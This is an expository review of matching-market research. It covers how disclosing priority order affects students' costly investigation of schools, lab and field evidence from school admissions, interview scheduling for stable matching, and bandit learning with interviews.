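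If the first student knows that all three rooms are available, she takes the one worth 8 without visiting the uncertain room. A visit would raise the average value of her room to 9, but the cost of the visit would reduce that to 7.8. The second student then chooses between the uncertain room and the one worth 5. She visits the uncertain room and gets 6.3 on average after the cost. The third student gets 5 on average, so the total is 19.3.

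If the first student visited the uncertain room anyway, she would lose 0.2. But half the time she would like it and leave the room worth 8 for someone else, so the other two would gain 0.85 between them. The total would be 19.95.

A housing office can achieve this by keeping the order and the remaining rooms secret. It advises a student to visit whenever the uncertain room and at least one other are still available, then asks her for a ranking. When she gets this advice, she doesn't know whether the room worth 8 has gone. There is a two-thirds chance that it is still available, in which case she loses 0.2 on average by visiting. If it has gone, she gains 1.3. Her expected gain from visiting is therefore 0.3, so she follows the advice.

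Before the lottery, each student expects 6.65 under the secretive policy instead of 6.43. Bade's theorem, which favours serial dictatorship with a fixed order, doesn't rule out this gain, because once the order is fixed, the student who is first is worse off under the secretive policy.

The loss from full disclosure can be much larger than in this example. In Noda's 2017 working paper on the same problem, a visit costs 1. Suppose the uncertain room is worth 100 to one student in ten and nothing to the rest, and there are many other rooms worth slightly more than 90. Students who can have one of those rooms won't visit the uncertain one, because a one-in-ten chance of gaining just under 10 doesn't cover the cost. If enough of them did visit, the room would almost certainly go to someone it suited. By Noda's formulas, the room can contribute as little as about 18 after costs under full disclosure,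 compared with nearly 90 under the best policy. But this loss is on only one of a great many rooms, so the average loss per student is very small.

### When everyone would like the same school

The discussion so far has assumed that different schools suit different students. *School choice with costly information acquisition* (Maxey, 2024) also considers schools whose quality is uncertain but the same for everyone. In that case, students who investigate can harm those with lower priority.

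Suppose two students choose in turn between two schools with one place each. One school is worth 4, and the other is worth either 10 to both students or 0 to both, with equal probability. If the first student doesn't investigate, she takes the uncertain school, worth 5 on average, and the second student gets 4. If she investigates, she takes the uncertain school only when it is good. Her average rises to 7, but the second student's falls to 2, because the uncertain school is available to him only when it is bad. The total is 9 either way, so whatever the first student spends on investigating is wasted for the group.

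Maxey finds that when tastes are purely individual, students do better as a group if they search in turn than if they all search at once. When quality is common to everyone, searching in turn may be worse. In that case, a higher cost of search can even raise total welfare.

Real schools have both kinds of quality. Most families care about a school's exam results, while its distance from home or its music teaching matters more to some than to others. The case for encouraging families to investigate is much stronger for the second kind.

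### Three students in line

Artemov and Pan (2026), in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, study how much students should know about their position in the order in which they choose schools. In their setting, three students choose in turn between two schools. School A has one seat and is worth 30 Australian dollars. School B has room for everyone, and its value to each student is independently 40 or 10 dollars, with equal probability. Before choosing, each student can pay to learn her own value for B.

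A student who hasn't learned prefers A, because B is worth only 25 on average. The first student can always have A, so learning helps her when B turns out to be worth 40. She then gains 10, and this happens half the time, so learning is worth 5 to her.

The second student has a choice only if the first leaves A free. If the first student hasn't learned, she takes A, and learning is worth nothing to the second. If the first student has learned, she chooses B half the time, so learning is worth half of 5, or 2.5, to the second. By the same reasoning, learning is worth 1.25 to the third student if both of the others learn, and nothing otherwise.

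Now suppose two students know only that they are in the top two, with each equally likely to be first or second. If one learns, learning is worth (5 + 2.5)/2 = 3.75 to the other. Both are therefore willing to learn when it costs between 2.5 and 3.75, whereas a student who knew she was second would not be.

The group is also better off if the second student learns at these costs. Her learning is worth 2.5 to her, and it gives the third student an extra 25 per cent chance of getting A instead of B, which is worth another 1.25. The total benefit is 3.75, but she considers only her own 2.5. The table shows what happens when learning costs 3.

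| What students know | Who learns | Value of places | Cost of learning | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about their place | Nobody | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Whether they are in the top two | First and second | 91.25 | 6 | 85.25 |
| Their exact place | First | 87.5 | 3 | 84.5 |

When all three students face the same cost and it lies outside this range, full disclosure does at least as well as partial disclosure. Within the range, the calculation for partial disclosure assumes that students coordinate on the better outcome, which they may not do. If one of the top two expects the other not to learn, learning is worth only 2.5 to her, so she won't learn either.

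This result seems to conflict with Artemov's earlier finding that it helps to tell students their place. But in the earlier model, a student who knows her place can predict exactly which schools will admit her. In the new one, the second student has only a chance of getting A, and full disclosure discourages students like her. Artemov and Pan also analyse a large market in which nobody knows how many seats A will have. Partial disclosure again beats full disclosure at moderate costs. At higher costs full disclosure is better, because under partial disclosure either too many visits are wasted or students stop investigating altogether.

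### What happened in the laboratory

Artemov and Pan tested the model on 180 people at the University of Melbourne. Sixty-three knew their exact place, 54 knew only whether they were in the top two, and 63 knew nothing about their place. In each situation, participants stated the most they would pay to learn. Artemov and Pan then combined the answers into every possible group of three and calculated what each group would have earned.

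The table shows average total payoffs in dollars when all three students have the same cost, with the theoretical predictions in brackets.

| Cost of learning | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 82.9 (87.1) | 83.5 (87.7) | 84.8 (87.7) |
| 2.6 | 80.4 (84.7) | 81.0 (86.1) | 82.5 (84.9) |
| 3.0 | 79.9 (80.0) | 80.8 (85.3) | 81.4 (84.5) |

Full disclosure did best at all three costs, even where partial disclosure should have done better. Artemov and Pan also looked at students with different costs, which gave 27 combinations in total. Averaged over all 27, groups earned 82.8 dollars with full disclosure, 81.5 with partial disclosure and 80.9 with none. They would have earned 80 if nobody had learned anything. Full disclosure's advantage over partial disclosure was statistically significant in 13 combinations, and its advantage over no disclosure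 was significant in 21.

To find out why, they ran three linked experiments with the same people:

1. Each person played with two computerised students and knew whether each of them had learned.
2. Each person played with two other people and knew only their costs of learning. The payoffs above come from this experiment.
3. Each person played alone and knew the probability that A would be available.

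A student who knows that she is in the top two, and that the other student in the top two has learned, has a 75 per cent chance of finding A available. In the first experiment she has to work this out, and in the third she reads it on the screen. Either way, she should be willing to pay up to 3.75. If she gets only the first experiment wrong, she has trouble seeing how other people's decisions affect her chances, but if she makes the same mistake in both, she has trouble using the odds even when she knows them.

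The first experiment also shows that poor coordination can't explain the results. People knew what the other students had done, so they had nothing to coordinate, and full disclosure still did best overall.

Many people did not understand that they should pay more for information when others ahead of them had learned. Among those whose chances depended on others, 40 per cent raised the limit on what they would pay in response under full disclosure, compared with 33 per cent under partial disclosure and 19 per cent with no disclosure. With no disclosure, slightly more people lowered their limit than raised it. About half of all responses were inconsistent or showed no change.

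Among people who knew nothing about their place, mistakes in responding to stated odds in the third experiment did not predict mistakes in the first, so their main problem was working out their chances. Under full disclosure the two were closely related, and each extra dollar of error in the third experiment went with about 86 cents of extra error in the first. Under partial disclosure the figure was about 44 cents. Full disclosure seems to remove some of the strategic confusion, but some people still don't know how to use the odds they are given. The comparison isn't perfect, because the third experiment always came last, when people had more practice and may have been tired.

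Disclosure didn't help people predict each other. In 40 to 44 per cent of cases, they correctly guessed how many of the other two would learn, whatever they knew about their own place. On average, they also bought too little information, unlike the people in Chen and He's experiment, who offered too much for it. Artemov and Pan suggest that the difference may be due to their 15 practice rounds, in which subjects started by buying too much and gradually bought less.

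School systems have been giving applicants more information. Queensland used to report school leavers' results in 25 broad bands, but since 2020 it has given them a precise rank. New York City began showing families their lottery numbers in 2022, after parents campaigned for it. In 2024 it introduced a tool that rates a student's chance at each high-school programme as high, medium or low. Some families found these categories confusing, which is consistent with the laboratory finding that stating the odds is not enough.

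### Evidence from real admissions

A laboratory experiment can't show whether students in real markets learn their preferences as they go along. Artemov and Pan point to several field studies that suggest they do.

Germany's university admissions clearinghouse runs the first part of deferred acceptance in real time, so a student may hold one offer well before others arrive. In *Preference Discovery in University Admissions* (2022), Grenet, He and Kübler found that students were more likely to rank a programme highly if its offer came early, even though early offers were not from more desirable programmes. Costly learning predicts this, since a student with an offer knows that time spent investigating that programme won't be wasted. But it could also happen because students become attached to a place they already have, or take an early offer as a sign that the university wants them.

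Narita (2018), in *Match or Mismatch?*, studied New York City's high-school admissions, where families can apply again after the first assignment. A substantial share of students changed their choices after learning more about the schools. Their new choices depended more on personal circumstances, such as distance, language and who else attended the school. Artemov's argument depends on learning having this effect, because students relieve crowding only if they discover different favourites. Some families may instead have moved house or changed their minds about what they wanted, and a revised list alone doesn't show why they revised it.

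Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, studied warnings to applicants in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, who were at high risk of not getting a place at any school on their list. They used a randomised trial and compared applicants just above and just below the risk level that triggered a warning. About 22 per cent of those warned added schools to their list, which cut their risk of not getting a place by 58 per cent. Many had been too optimistic about their chances and had stopped searching too early.

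In Artemov and Pan's model, a student who gets bad news about her chances investigates less, whereas applicants in Chile and New Haven who got such news looked further. The results differ because real applicants who learn that their favourite schools are out of reach have a reason to look for others. The student in the model has only one school to learn about, and she gets a place there whatever happens.

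### Families who don't know what they are missing

Families may also fail to investigate because they misjudge what they would gain. *Search and Biased Beliefs in Education Markets* (2026) links surveys and school applications to data on how Chilean parents used a school-search website, which the researchers built with the education ministry. An earlier version of the paper reports that families did not know all the schools and had wrong beliefs about those they did know. These errors distorted how much they expected to gain from searching. A family that underestimates the schools it hasn't seen will stop early even if another search would take almost no effort.

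This makes it harder to interpret experiments that give families free information. Hastings, Van Weelden and Weinstein, in *Preferences, Information, and Parental Choice Behavior in Public School Choice*, gave families in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, a simple sheet of schools' average test scores, in some cases with estimated odds of admission. Corcoran, Jennings and colleagues, in *Leveling the Playing Field for High School Choice*, worked with 165 high-poverty middle schools in New York City. Students at some of them got a one-page list of nearby high schools with graduation rates of at least 70 per cent, which changed where they applied. Such a list saves families the effort of looking up graduation rates, but it may also tell them about schools they had never heard of.

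Estimates of how much poor information harms families depend on which explanation the model assumes. Ajayi and Sidibé (2023), in *School Choice Under Imperfect Information*, assume costly search and estimate that secondary-school students in Ghana travel three times as far as they need to. They propose asking students which features they want in a school, such as a short journey, and letting the system find schools that match. This would help a student who can't investigate every school, and also one who doesn't know a suitable school exists. Telling the second student her odds would do little for her, because she wouldn't think to look up that school.

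## Can a few cheap interviews replace long trial and error?

An employer and an applicant can both learn about each other in one interview. American medical graduates can rank a hospital in the national clearinghouse only if they have interviewed there. Rastegari, Condon and colleagues (2013) noted in *Two-Sided Matching with Partial Information* that students typically interviewed at 10 to 15 of about a thousand hospitals, and that a poor choice of interviews could leave them badly matched or without a place. Drummond and Boutilier (2014), in *Preference Elicitation and Interview Minimization in Stable Matchings*, cite figures showing that urology applicants averaged 11 interviews and spent between 1,000 and 5,000 dollars on them.

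### When an interview settles the matter

Rastegari and colleagues assume that interviews are exact, so anyone who has interviewed several options can rank them correctly. A planner chooses each interview based on earlier results and stops once the player-optimal stable matching is known for certain.

In the earlier market, a1 prefers p1 and a2 prefers p2, and the arms know their own preferences but the players don't know theirs. If p1 interviews both arms first and prefers a1, those two interviews are enough, but if it prefers a2, p2 has to interview both arms as well. Starting with p1 is therefore quicker when both players prefer a1, and starting with p2 is quicker when both prefer a2. The planner doesn't know which case holds, so no plan is best in every case.

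The problem is even harder in larger markets, where even someone who already knew everyone's true preferences would probably have no fast way to find the smallest set of interviews that proves which matching is player-optimal. Rastegari, Goldberg and Manlove (2016), in *Preference Elicitation in Matching Markets via Interviews*, proved a similar result for a planner who would accept any stable matching.

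The problem is easier when people already agree on rough tiers. Suppose everyone knows which two of four hospitals and which two of four residents are in the top tier. Top-tier residents will always end up at top-tier hospitals, so the 8 of 16 possible interviews that cross tiers are unnecessary. Rastegari and colleagues have a fast method that never needs more interviews than any other method, provided that everyone on one side starts with the same tiers and partners have to meet before they match.

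People can also compare some options without interviews. A resident may know that she prefers the East Coast to the West Coast, but still need to visit two Boston hospitals to choose between them. Drummond and Boutilier's method has people first divide their options into better, worse and uncertain groups, and reserves interviews for close comparisons that could still affect the matching.

It chooses its questions using a measure from Drummond and Boutilier's earlier paper, *Elicitation and Approximately Stable Matching with Partial Preferences*. For a proposed matching, the measure is the largest number of places by which both members of a blocking pair could move up their rankings, given what is still unknown. Drummond and Boutilier call this "maximum regret", but it is not a cumulative loss or a wasted inspection. When the measure reaches zero, the matching is certain to be stable.

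Drummond and Boutilier simulated markets with 300 people on each side, who needed interviews to compare options fewer than four places apart. When people had similar tastes, they needed about 7 questions and 10 interviews each. When their rankings were completely random, 3 interviews were enough. The number of questions grew slowly with the size of the market, but the number of interviews did not.

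*Efficient Interview Scheduling for Stable Matching* (Babaioff, Gil and Romm, 2026) uses even fewer interviews by accepting a weaker kind of stability. In an *interim-stable* matching, each matched pair has interviewed, and no two people would both prefer each other to their partners, judging by interviews where they have met and by prior expectations where they haven't. Two people who never met might still have preferred each other to their partners if they had interviewed.

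Suppose all arms look alike beforehand and each interview has an even chance of going better than expected. A player then needs two interviews on average to find an arm that exceeds expectations, and has no reason to switch from it to one it hasn't interviewed. In large markets, Babaioff and colleagues' algorithm needs about two interviews per player on average, and no algorithm that guarantees interim stability can always use noticeably fewer.

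Some players will need many more than two interviews. *Stable Matching with Interviews* (2025) gives a lower bound of order log N interviews per participant, even when all options look alike. This bound probably applies to the participant who does the most interviews, since in a large market someone is likely to have a long run of disappointing ones.

### How much people have to communicate

A platform also has to find out what people have learned. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved in 2015 that, in the worst case, finding a stable matching requires communication per participant that grows in proportion to the size of the market. Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2017), in *Communication Requirements and Informative Signaling in Matching Markets*, argue that this much communication is implausible in markets with many thousands of people, and look for conditions under which less is enough.

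In the main model, an employer's value for a worker is the sum of a score that the worker knows, based on visible qualifications, and a random personal component. Employers contact the workers they especially like and announce minimum qualifications, which they raise as applications come in. Workers apply only to employers who have contacted them or whose requirements they meet. Communication per participant grows roughly like the square root of the market's size, so in a market 100 times as large, communication per participant is only about 10 times as high. If both sides fall into known tiers, with random preferences within each tier, two rounds of messages are enough and communication per participant grows even more slowly.

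These results all assume comparisons without noise, so a single comparison shows which of two options someone prefers, however close the options are. The difficulty comes from the number of people and the pattern of their preferences, and Δ doesn't appear in the bounds. Noisy interviews again require around 1/Δ² samples.

### Sampling an arm without applying to it

*Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026; also circulated as *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews*) adds interviews to the bandit model. In each round, a player interviews at least two arms and then applies to one of them. Each interview gives both sides a noisy signal of how much they would value the match. For example, a video creator might try out two brands' products in test posts before asking one of them for sponsorship. The arms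 may also be learning their preferences, and there are at least as many arms as players.

With a platform, two interviews per player per round are enough. The platform runs player-proposing deferred acceptance on everyone's current estimates to assign each player an arm. Each player interviews that arm and a second one from a rota that covers all K arms every K rounds, then applies to the assigned arm.

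In the standard bandit model, the loss grows like log T because every sample of an inferior arm uses up a round. Here the second interview lets the player explore without giving up its match. With only one interview, exploring another arm would prevent the player from applying to its stable partner in that round.

The player can therefore keep exploring forever at no cost in regret. After t rounds, it has sampled every arm about t/K times. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that it wrongly ranks a given worse arm above its stable partner is at most

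4·exp(−tΔ²/(2K)),

where Δ is the smallest gap between anyone's partner in the player-optimal stable matching and another option. With two arms and a gap of 0.5, this is 0.8 per cent after 100 rounds and 0.0015 per cent after 200. The chance falls so fast that its sum over all rounds is finite. It is at most 8K/Δ², or 64 rounds in this example, whether the market lasts for a thousand rounds or a billion.

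The same argument applies to the arms' mistakes. Each of the N players has at most K arms to compare with its partner, and each of the K arms has at most N players to compare with its own. Adding up these possible mistakes bounds the optimal stable regret by a term of order NK²/Δ², which doesn't depend on T.

That bound can be large. Ignoring constants, it is lower than explore-then-Gale-Shapley's bound of K log T/Δ² only if log T exceeds NK. With ten players and ten arms, this would take more than 10^43 rounds.

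Much of the problem comes from the proof, which counts a round several times if several participants make mistakes in it. With ten of each and a gap of 0.1, there are up to 180 comparisons, each wrong for up to 8,000 rounds, which gives a total of 1.44 million. If participants base their rankings on the rota interviews alone, counting each round only once reduces the total to about 15,000. In general, this way of counting gives a bound of order K log(NK)/Δ².

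It also casts doubt on the paper's lower bound. Mirfakhar and colleagues argue that no algorithm can beat the order of NK/Δ², because a player has to apply to an arm to find out how the arm ranks it against each rival. But in their model the arms learn about players from interviews, and the platform sees the arms' estimates, so players don't have to apply to reveal these rankings. With 1,000 players and 1,000 arms, NK/Δ² is 1,000,000/Δ², while counting each round once gives an upper bound of about 34,000/Δ². The difference grows with the size of the market, so the lower bound can't be correct in general.

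### Why an arm may need to leave a post vacant

Without a platform, the right rankings may not be enough to produce a stable matching. In an example from Mirfakhar and colleagues, players p1 and p2 both prefer arm a1 to arm a2. Arm a1 prefers p1, and arm a2 prefers p2. The only stable matching pairs p1 with a1 and p2 with a2.

Suppose a1 mistakenly believes that it prefers p2 to p1. It rejects p1 and hires p2, so p1 goes to a2. a1 later learns from interviews that it prefers p1, but p1 doesn't know this and keeps applying to a2. Since p2 is a1's only applicant, a1 keeps hiring p2. The matching remains unstable even though everyone's beliefs about their own preferences are now correct.

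Arm a1 can fix this by hiring nobody for one round:

1. It turns p2 away, and its post appears on a public list of vacancies.
2. Player p1 sees the vacancy and applies to a1 again. So does p2, because a1 hasn't rejected it for a rival. Arm a1 hires p1.
3. Player p2 now knows that it has lost to a rival, so it applies to a2, which is free.

If p1 values a1 at 0.9 and a2 at 0.4, it would lose 0.5 in every round without the correction. The correction leaves player p2 unmatched for two rounds.

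Under the rule in the paper, an arm keeps track of the players it has rejected in favor of a rival since its last vacancy. If it now ranks one of them above its best current applicant, it stays vacant for one round. An arm that knows its preferences from the start never has to do this. An arm on a central platform doesn't have to either, because the platform receives the corrected ranking and changes the matching itself.

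### What players need to see

The vacancy list also lets players coordinate. Once they have settled on a matching, a player whose ranking changes can apply to nobody for one round. Everyone treats the unexpected vacancy as the signal to run deferred acceptance again, which they do by proposing directly to the arms for 3N² rounds (300 rounds for N = 10 players).

If the public list also shows which arms have changed whom they hire, without naming anyone, players don't have to coordinate. Each player avoids arms that have rejected it for a rival, but considers an arm again once that arm appears on the list. The table shows the bounds for both approaches. (α-reducible markets are those that always contain a pair of mutual favourites.)

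| Method | Public signal | Markets | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central platform | None | All | NK²/Δ² |
| Players coordinate | Vacancies | α-reducible | N³K²/Δ² |
| Players coordinate | Vacancies | All | N⁴K²/Δ² |
| Players act alone | Vacancies and changes | α-reducible | N³K²/Δ² |
| Players act alone, with three interviews | Vacancies and changes | All | N⁵K⁴/(εΔ²) |

None of the bounds grow with T, but ε in the last row is tiny. With two players and two arms, 1/ε is at least 4^36, or almost 5 × 10^21. As with conflict-avoiding UCB, this is because the proof relies on a long series of lucky random choices eventually occurring. The method in that row also lets a player apply to a new arm and its previous one at the same time, so it can keep its old match if the new arm rejects it.

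In general markets, only the bound for the setting with a platform covers optimal stable regret. Without a platform, players can settle on the player-pessimal stable matching. Every arm then has its best stable partner and no reason to change whom it hires, so the players get no signal to look elsewhere.

### Paying for the interviews

These guarantees assume interviews are free. If an interview costs 0.01, two per round cost each player 200 over 10,000 rounds and 20,000 over a million. The total interview cost grows in proportion to T, even though regret doesn't. In an earlier example with two players, two arms and gaps of 0.5, explore-then-commit lost only about 57 over 10,000 rounds without any interviews, though the platform had to know Δ.

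A sensible player would stop exploring at some point. Suppose everyone stops after τ rounds and keeps the matching they have reached. Let c be the price of an interview and M the number of comparisons that matter. Apart from losses during exploration, each player's expected cost is at most

cτ + 4MT·exp(−τΔ²/(2K)).

The first term is the price of the exploratory interviews, and the second is the expected loss from settling on the wrong matching. Their sum is smallest when

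τ = (2K/Δ²)·log(2MTΔ²/(Kc)).

In a market with two players and two arms, where both sides are learning, the gap is 0.5 and the price of an interview is 0.01, players should stop exploring after about 221 rounds if the market lasts 10,000 rounds, and after about 295 if it lasts a million. Each player then spends about 2.2 or 2.9 on exploratory interviews, instead of the 100 or 10,000 they would spend if they never stopped exploring. If the price were ten times as high, players would stop only 37 rounds earlier.

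The logarithm of T, the length of the market, appears again here because a wrong final choice does more harm in a longer market, so it is worth gathering more information to be more certain. In Weitzman's model, the decision to stop searching depends on the person's fallback, but here it also depends on how long she will live with the result.

Players usually don't know Δ, so they can't calculate this stopping point in advance. They could stop once their confidence intervals separate, but a near-tie would keep them interviewing for a long time. A player also has little reason to pay for interviews to resolve its own near-tie, even if another player needs the answer. In the earlier example, p2 could lose 0.5 a round because of p1's near-tie of 0.01. If each interview costs 0.01, p1 would lose as much by interviewing in every round as by choosing the wrong arm permanently. A platform might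 therefore have to subsidise p1's interviews for p2's sake.

Stopping exploration removes only one of the two interviews per round. The model still requires a player to interview the arm it applies to, even one it has worked with for years. Over 10,000 rounds, these interviews cost each player another 100. Arms could avoid this cost by letting returning players skip the interview.

### What counts as an interview

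The model also assumes that an interview is as informative as a round of work. Each gives a sample from the same distribution, so enough interviews will always reveal the true ranking. If an employer tends to overrate confident candidates in interviews, more interviews will only make it surer of its mistaken ratings. It would then have to learn from the work itself, and exploring would again mean giving up a round with a better partner.

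Arms also have to interview everyone who asks, and Mirfakhar and colleagues say their interviews are closer to an open house or a careers fair. This requirement matters less with a platform, because the rota and the assigned matches never give an arm more than two interviews a round. Without a platform, many players may want to interview with the same arm. By contrast, in the deadlocks that Immorlica and colleagues study, people won't spend time on an inspection unless they are guaranteed a match if it goes well.

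Players in the algorithm choose where to apply before they see that round's interview results, so the results affect only later rounds. A real applicant would usually interview with several employers and then apply to the one that seemed best. Mirfakhar and colleagues leave this version of the problem open and suggest that it may need a benchmark other than a fixed stable matching.

Arms could also abuse the option to leave a post vacant. If there is only one stable matching and the market settles on it, an arm can't get a better permanent partner this way. But if there are several, a well-timed rejection can sometimes move the market to one the arm prefers. Players see only that the post is vacant, so they can't tell whether the arm is correcting a mistake or holding out for someone better.
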